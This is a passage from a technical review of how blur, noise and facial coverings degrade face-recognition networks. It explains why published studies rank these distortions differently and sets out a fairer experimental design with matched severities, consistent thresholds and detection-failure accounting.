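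They explain only part of the harm from a band over the eyes. The eyes and eyebrows have nearly three times the mouth's share, which fits the covering tests. But the nose has a much larger share than either, so one would expect covering it to do the most damage. In most of the 2021 comparisons, covering the nose did hurt ArcFace and LightCNN more than covering the eyes. In the 2016 tests, however, all three networks did far worse with the eyes and eyebrows covered than with the nose covered.

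The width of the band may partly explain this difference. A band across the whole picture covers the eyes, the bridge of the nose, any glasses and the skin on both sides, and a tall one also covers the eyebrows. This removes influential pixels from several rows of the table at once. Size can't be the only factor, because the beard shape in the 2018 study also hid a large area and did much less damage to most of the networks.

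Movement is another possible reason. The same researchers noticed that changes of expression moved the mouth but not the eyebrows, so an influential spot at the edge of the lips in one photograph fell on the cheek in another. A network trained on many expressions might learn to rely more on features that stay in place after alignment. This explanation is speculative because it rests on a few example pictures, and nobody has tested it by training networks with and without varied expressions.

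An average map also hides differences between people. In the first layer of an 18-layer ArcFace network, maps had an average overlap of 0.32 for photographs of the same person and 0.09 for different people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers aligned each person's photographs to one another, which probably accounts for some of that gap. For one of the ten people, 15% of the influential pixels lay on eyeglasses and 0.2% on the eyes, so the models apparently treated the glasses as part of that face.

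Covering the features is the more direct test. *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021) compared nine types of covering and found that hiding the eyes reduced accuracy considerably, while hiding the mouth reduced it much less. The pattern was similar for every method tested.

The lower face matters too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) grouped real photographs by which features were visible, and found that accuracy fell by large margins when the nose and mouth, or the forehead, were hidden in at least one photograph of a pair. These photographs may also differ in pose or lighting, so the hidden features may not explain the whole drop. The test also counted the nose and mouth together, so it doesn't show how much each one matters.

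### Failures of detection and alignment

All of these effects occur after the program has found and aligned the face. If the detector finds no face, the network computes no embedding. If it misplaces the landmarks, the misaligned crop can cause errors even when the distortion alone would have caused few.

Kang and colleagues also tested commercial face recognition services, which rejected photographs with noise or covered features more often than blurred or compressed ones. This suggests that noise and coverings break detection more often. The photographs were tightly cropped faces, which may be harder for a detector than ordinary photographs. Masks also caused some detection failures in the webcam study.

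An eye band can interfere with face alignment because it covers the centres of the eyes, which are two of the five landmarks usually used. Goswami and colleagues located the landmarks before they drew the band, but if a network's own alignment step ran afterwards, some of the damage attributed to hidden eyes may have come from a bad crop. Aligning the clean photograph first and adding the band to the finished crop would separate the two causes.

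Bad alignment mostly causes missed matches, as in the tests by Kim, Yun and Ro, but it can also raise the similarity scores between different people. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) compared 500 clean portraits with one another, first as aligned crops and then as whole photographs. With whole photographs, the average score between different people rose by 0.072 for MobileFace, a small open-source network, and by only 0.008 to 0.016 for three others. Both tests used the same portraits, so the difference came entirely from how the program prepared them. With a threshold chosen for aligned faces, MobileFace would probably accept more strangers when alignment failed, even if the photographs were sharp.

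## Why studies rank the two kinds of distortion differently

Goswami and colleagues found in 2018 that covering the eyes harmed recognition more than any other distortion they tried on the police portraits of MEDS. In the 2024 benchmark by Kang and colleagues, noise harmed recognition far more than coverings did. Averaged over 19 open-source models and five severity levels, LFW accuracy was 99.4% on clean photographs, 97.2% with glasses and fringes, 93.2% with randomly placed ellipses and 83.6% with Gaussian noise.

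Part of the conflict comes from the word "occlusion". In the 2024 benchmark, that category contains only image-level distortions, namely random ellipses, frost and spatter. Glasses and fringes are a separate category. The benchmark has no black band over the eyes, so it did not test the distortion that did the most harm in 2018.

The age of the models does not fully explain the conflict between studies. FaceNet, an early model from 2015, averaged 87.8% with Gaussian noise, 93.7% with ellipses and 94.8% with glasses and fringes in the same benchmark. The average of all 19 models follows the same order, which suggests that much of the conflict comes from the design of the tests.

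### The main studies side by side

| Study | Models | Photographs | Image altered | Aligned before distortion? | Severity | Measure | More harmful kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karahan and colleagues (2016) | VGG-Face, AlexNet, GoogLeNet | LFW | Probe | Unclear | Noise σ 10–50, blur σ 1–5; five fixed coverings | Right person ranked first | About equal at the worst settings |
| Goswami and colleagues, MEDS | OpenFace, VGG-Face, LightCNN, L-CSSE | Police portraits | Random half of all images | Unclear | One noise setting, 4–10 grid lines; three fixed coverings | GAR at 1% FAR | Face-level |
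| Goswami and colleagues, PaSC | The same four | Snapshots | Random half of all images | Unclear | The same | GAR at 1% FAR | Image-level, except for L-CSSE |
| Majumdar and colleagues | LightCNN-29, SENet50, ResNet50, ArcFace | MORPH, MUCT | One in each pair | Unclear | Blur σ 2–4, noise σ 10–40 and others; seven fixed coverings | GAR at 1% FAR | Depends on severity |
| Kang and colleagues | 19 open-source models | LFW, CFP-FP, YouTube Faces | Apparently both | Yes | Five levels of each distortion | Accuracy on balanced pairs | Image-level (noise) |
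| Bhatta and colleagues (2025) | FaceNet, ArcFace, AdaFace, TransFace | MFAD, MORPH | Probe | Unclear | Blur σ 5, 28 × 28 pixels; one style of sunglasses | Correct predictions of gallery membership | Low resolution; blur and sunglasses about equal |

Only the MEDS and PaSC rows share a design. Every other pair of rows differs in several columns, so the table alone can't show which difference changed the ranking.

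Even a single paper can use different tests for the two kinds of distortion. Narayan and Patel measured the effect of blur on pairs of ordinary photographs, but measured the effect of covered facial features on TinyFace, where the faces are already tiny and the task is to search a gallery. The two results therefore aren't comparable.

### Blur widths and covered areas have no common scale

Blur is measured by its width in pixels, noise by its standard deviation in brightness levels, and a covering by its area and position. These measures have no common scale, so they don't show how much blur is as severe as covering both eyes. Researchers who average over severity levels therefore have to choose the levels for each distortion separately, and their choice can determine how the distortions rank.

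Take a model with the following invented accuracies.

| Level | Blur | Covering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 2 | 98% | 94% |
| 3 | 94% | 91% |
| 4 | 80% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 85% |
| Average of levels 1–3 | 97.0% | 94.0% |
| Average of levels 1–5 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

With the same model and photographs, an experimenter who stops at level 3 finds the covering worse by 3 points, but one who continues to level 5 finds the blur worse by almost 5. The curves cross because the blur curve stays flat and then drops steeply, like the curves Nakamura fitted, while the covering curve falls steadily.

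ArcFace's results in the 2024 benchmark cross in the same way. Kang and colleagues give noise strength as a fraction of the brightness range, converted here to the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| Level | Noise σ | Accuracy with noise | Area under ellipses | Accuracy with ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 98.93% | 5% | 98.83% |
| 2 | 31 | 98.42% | 10% | 97.68% |
| 3 | 46 | 96.47% | 15% | 95.73% |
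| 4 | 66 | 91.02% | 20% | 91.97% |
| 5 | 97 | 81.22% | 25% | 88.70% |
| Average | | 93.21% | | 94.58% |

The ellipses did slightly more harm than noise at the first three levels, though the gap at level 1 was only six pairs out of 6,000. Noise did more harm at the last two levels, where it was stronger than any Gaussian noise in the 2016 or 2021 studies. Without those two levels, the average would be 97.9% with noise and 97.4% with ellipses, and the ranking of the two distortions for ArcFace would reverse.

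The ranking would not reverse for AdaFace or TransFace, which lost more accuracy to noise than to ellipses at every level. However, AdaFace's published average under Gaussian noise is doubtful, because the benchmark gives 87.68% but the five separate results average 92.92%. Using 92.92% instead would nearly halve the loss from noise, though noise would still be more harmful than ellipses.

The table below uses the 2021 results to roughly compare blur with covering the eyes. For each network, it gives the blur width that would produce the same GAR as covering the eyes, estimated by linear interpolation between the published blur results.

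| Network | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | σ ≈ 3.1 | σ ≈ 3.4 |
| LightCNN-29 | σ ≈ 3.1 | σ ≈ 3.3 |
| SENet50 | σ ≈ 3.1 | σ ≈ 3.4 |
| ResNet50 | σ ≈ 4.0 | σ ≈ 3.6 |

A study that used only blur with a σ of 2 would have found covered eyes worse than blur in all eight cases. With a σ of 4, it would have found blur worse in seven cases and a tie in the eighth. The amount of blur that is as harmful as covered eyes also varies with the network and the people photographed, so even a careful measurement of it may not apply to another test.

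### Matching severities by human performance

One way to choose comparable severities is to find the levels of blur and face covering that people find equally hard. The methods for this come from psychophysics, the study of how perception changes as a stimulus changes in measured steps. *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable* (Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) applied these methods to VGG-Face, FaceNet, OpenFace, a small three-layer network and OpenBR, an older program with hand-designed features.

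They first removed everyone whom a program confused with someone else or failed to match on clean photographs, and set a threshold that separated the remaining people perfectly. Of 1,000 LFW images, only OpenBR had to drop any. They then altered the probes at 200 strengths for each of nine distortions, including blur, several kinds of noise and a "linear occlusion", with smaller steps near the unaltered image. The threshold stayed fixed. At each strength δ they calculated

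match rate(δ) = people whose altered photograph still reaches the threshold / all people kept

and plotted the match rate against δ. The curve shows where a program starts to fail, which an average over five levels hides.

VGG-Face withstood the distortions best overall. OpenBR beat several of the deep networks in most experiments, although many programs beat it easily on standard datasets. The FaceNet implementation usually failed well before OpenFace, despite scoring 99.2% on LFW against OpenFace's 92.9%. The researchers suspect this is because its developers had removed difficult pictures, including partly covered faces, from its training set. On computer-generated faces, closing the eyes sharply lowered the match rates of FaceNet, OpenFace and OpenBR but did not affect the other two.

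Fourteen people did a similar task. They saw a face for 50 milliseconds, then coloured noise for half a second, and then chose the most similar of three pictures. They did well with photographs but struggled with generated faces, which looked more alike. Under blur and reduced contrast, people and models seemed to fail in similar ways.

A researcher could compare the two kinds of distortion by finding the amount of blur and the amount of eye covering at which people choose correctly 80% of the time, then testing the models at those two settings. Richard Webster and colleagues did not do this, and their linear occlusion apparently didn't follow the facial features. From their description, each probe also seems to be an altered copy of the gallery photograph, which is easier to match than a second photograph of the same person.

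The main objection to matching distortions by human performance is that people cope unusually well with noise, as Karahan and colleagues observed in 2016. The matched noise would therefore be very strong, and the models would look especially weak against it. That result would show where models fall short of people, but not which distortion does more harm.

In a study of object recognition, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 7,718 people and found that different types of noise affected them about equally, while neural networks reacted differently to each. Distortion settings that are equally hard for people can therefore be unequally hard for a network, even among image-level distortions.

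### Matching severities by image quality

A formula can replace the human participants. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, based theirs on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a measure of how much of the original picture's visual information survives an alteration. They defined visual change as

Δ = 1 − VIF

so 0 means no loss of quality and 1 means that no visual information is left. They set Δ to 0 when an alteration is invisible or improves the picture. The same brightness setting can make a dark photograph clearer and a bright one harder to read, and Δ distinguishes the two cases where the setting does not.

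Shen and colleagues used this scale to avoid preset levels. They chose distortion settings at random, grouped the resulting pictures by Δ, fitted a smooth accuracy curve s(Δ) and took the area under it:

robustness = ∫₀¹ s(Δ) dΔ

Each part of the scale then counts equally, no matter how many test images fall there. Researchers could compare noise and blur this way without deciding how much blur counts as "level 3".

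The method works less well for coverings. VIF treats an alteration as a weakening of the local signal plus added noise, and Shen and colleagues limit their method to pixel-level changes. A black band fits that description poorly because it adds sharp edges. VIF also doesn't account for which parts of a picture identify a person, so a patch over a detailed background could receive the same Δ as a patch over the eyes.

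Quality measures may also be poor guides to a network's errors. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics*, compared four measures with the accuracy of three object-recognition networks on 75 combinations of distortion and severity. They then tried to predict from the quality score whether a network would classify a picture correctly. The results ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Their explanation is that a quality measure can predict accuracy only if it responds to the same features as the network. VIF might do better because it also uses the original picture, whereas the measures they tested use only the altered one.

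They also built a measure guided by the recognition task, which tracked accuracy more closely. But comparing distortions on a scale fitted to recognition errors would be circular. If a researcher defines a blur and a covering as equally severe because they reduce one model's accuracy equally, testing that model can't show which is worse. Tian and colleagues' matched sunglasses and blur have this limit, although matched pairs can show whether a second model is relatively weaker against one of them.

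### Weighting each level by how often it occurs

A third approach drops the search for equal severity and estimates the errors a system would make in use. If p(k) is the share of photographs with a distortion at level k, and L(k) is the accuracy lost at that level, then

expected loss = Σ p(k) · L(k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one visitor in 20 wears sunglasses, which lower accuracy by 10 percentage points, and that every photograph has slight noise, which lowers it by 1 point. Across all visitors, sunglasses lower accuracy by 0.5 points and noise by 1 point. Noise is the milder distortion, but it causes twice as many errors because it affects every photograph.

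Shen and colleagues suggest a similar weighting for their own scale, with more weight on heavy snow for systems used in the Arctic. The weights are hard to find because none of the studies in the comparison table measured how often its severity levels occur in a working system. Frequencies from a passport gate, where staff can ask travellers to take off their sunglasses, would not suit a street camera. A weighted result is specific to a place and its users, so it can't show which kind of distortion is worse in general, but it is probably the more useful figure for someone choosing a system.

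### One altered photograph or two

Tests of combined degradations and of sunglasses suggest that altering both photographs in a pair tends to make image-level distortions look more harmful and coverings less harmful. However, masks on both photographs had mixed effects.

Part of the disagreement between the 2021 and 2024 studies could come from the number of photographs distorted in each pair. Majumdar and colleagues altered one photograph per pair. Kang and colleagues describe aligning the whole LFW collection and then distorting it, which would put noise in both.

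The 2018 method left about a quarter of the pairs undistorted, which understates the differences between severe distortions. For LightCNN on MEDS, the genuine accept rate (GAR) was 45 percentage points lower with the eye band than with bit noise. If the threshold stayed the same, removing the undistorted pairs would widen that gap to about 60 points.

### Thresholds and measures of accuracy

Resetting the threshold can reverse a ranking when one distortion raises impostor scores and the other does not. Suppose genuine and impostor scores follow bell curves of equal width with centres 4 standard deviations apart, and the threshold gives a FAR of 1% on clean photographs. A hypothetical covering lowers genuine scores by 1.5 standard deviations, while hypothetical noise lowers them by only 1 but also raises impostor scores by 1.

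| | Covering | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| GAR at the old threshold | 56.9% | 75.0% |
| FAR at the old threshold | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| GAR after resetting FAR to 1% | 56.9% | 37.2% |
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 89.4% | 84.1% |

A phone with a fixed threshold would reject its owner more often because of the covering, but admit nine times as many strangers because of the noise. A study that resets the threshold would rank the noise as worse. The deduced rise in VGG-Face's threshold in 2018 suggests this can happen with real networks.

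Accuracy and GAR can also rank distortions differently when a distortion affects people unevenly. If randomly placed patches make a tenth of genuine pairs score like strangers and leave the rest untouched, accuracy falls from the same clean scores to 93.0% and GAR at 1% FAR falls to 85.9%. If noise instead lowers every genuine score by 1 standard deviation, accuracy is 93.3% but GAR is only 75.0%. The patches are slightly worse than the noise by accuracy but much better by GAR. Kang and colleagues reported accuracy, while the 2018 and 2021 studies reported GAR, so their percentages can't be subtracted from one another.

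### Position of the covering and failures of detection

Random ellipses can cover the eyes or nose, but they can also cover the mouth, forehead or cheeks, which were largely unnecessary for ArcFace in the 2021 study. An average over random positions therefore mixes harmless coverings with harmful ones.

Two distortions can cover about the same area of a picture but hide different parts of the face. In a 112-pixel crop with the eyes 36 pixels apart, the 2018 eye band would cover 16% of the picture if ψ were 4, about the same area as the ellipses at level 3. The band would always cover both eyes, but the ellipses might miss both.

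How a study treats undetected faces can also reverse the ranking. Kang and colleagues sent distorted photographs to three commercial services and calculated accuracy both for the samples the service accepted and for all samples, counting rejections as failures.

| Service | Accepted samples: noise | Accepted samples: ellipses | All samples: noise | All samples: ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 99.2% | 97.9% | 10.0% | 58.8% |
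| iFLYTEK | 91.7% | 86.9% | 25.9% | 61.2% |
| Tencent | 95.9% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 58.9% |

For Aliyun and iFLYTEK, ellipses were worse than noise among accepted samples, but noise was far worse when rejected samples were also counted. The benchmark's results for open-source models exclude detection failures, so their ranking of the distortions may not hold for a complete system.

### Designing a fair comparison

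A fair test would apply both kinds of distortion to the same pairs of photographs and run the same models on them, including at least one early network and several recent ones. It would use both good portraits and poor snapshots, because the 2018 ranking changed between the two. The main test would align the photographs before distorting them. A second run would use the face detector on the distorted photographs and count every undetected face as a rejection.

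Researchers would need to test each distortion at perhaps 20 strengths, from no measurable effect to near-total failure. They would report blur width as a share of the distance between the eyes, noise in brightness levels at the network's input size, and coverings as a share of the face. They would publish the full curves of performance against strength so that readers could weight the results for a particular camera.

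Studies need to control separately for the position of the damage. Placing a patch of fixed size over the eyes, the nose, the mouth or a random part of the face would separate the effect of hiding a feature from the effect of hiding an area. Filling the same eye region with black, strong blur or noise would compare types of damage at a fixed position. This would avoid part of the scaling problem, since a black patch and a sufficiently strong blur both remove nearly all the detail in the region.

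The researchers would alter only the probe in one version and both photographs in another. For each version, they would report GAR and FAR at the threshold set on clean photographs, then GAR after resetting the threshold to a FAR of 1% and of 0.1%. Two photographs of each of 3,000 people would give 3,000 genuine pairs and nearly 9 million impostor comparisons. A GAR near 90% would then have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, and thousands of impostor scores would lie above the threshold for a FAR of 0.1%. With the 3,000 impostor pairs per group in the 2021 study, only three scores would lie above that threshold.
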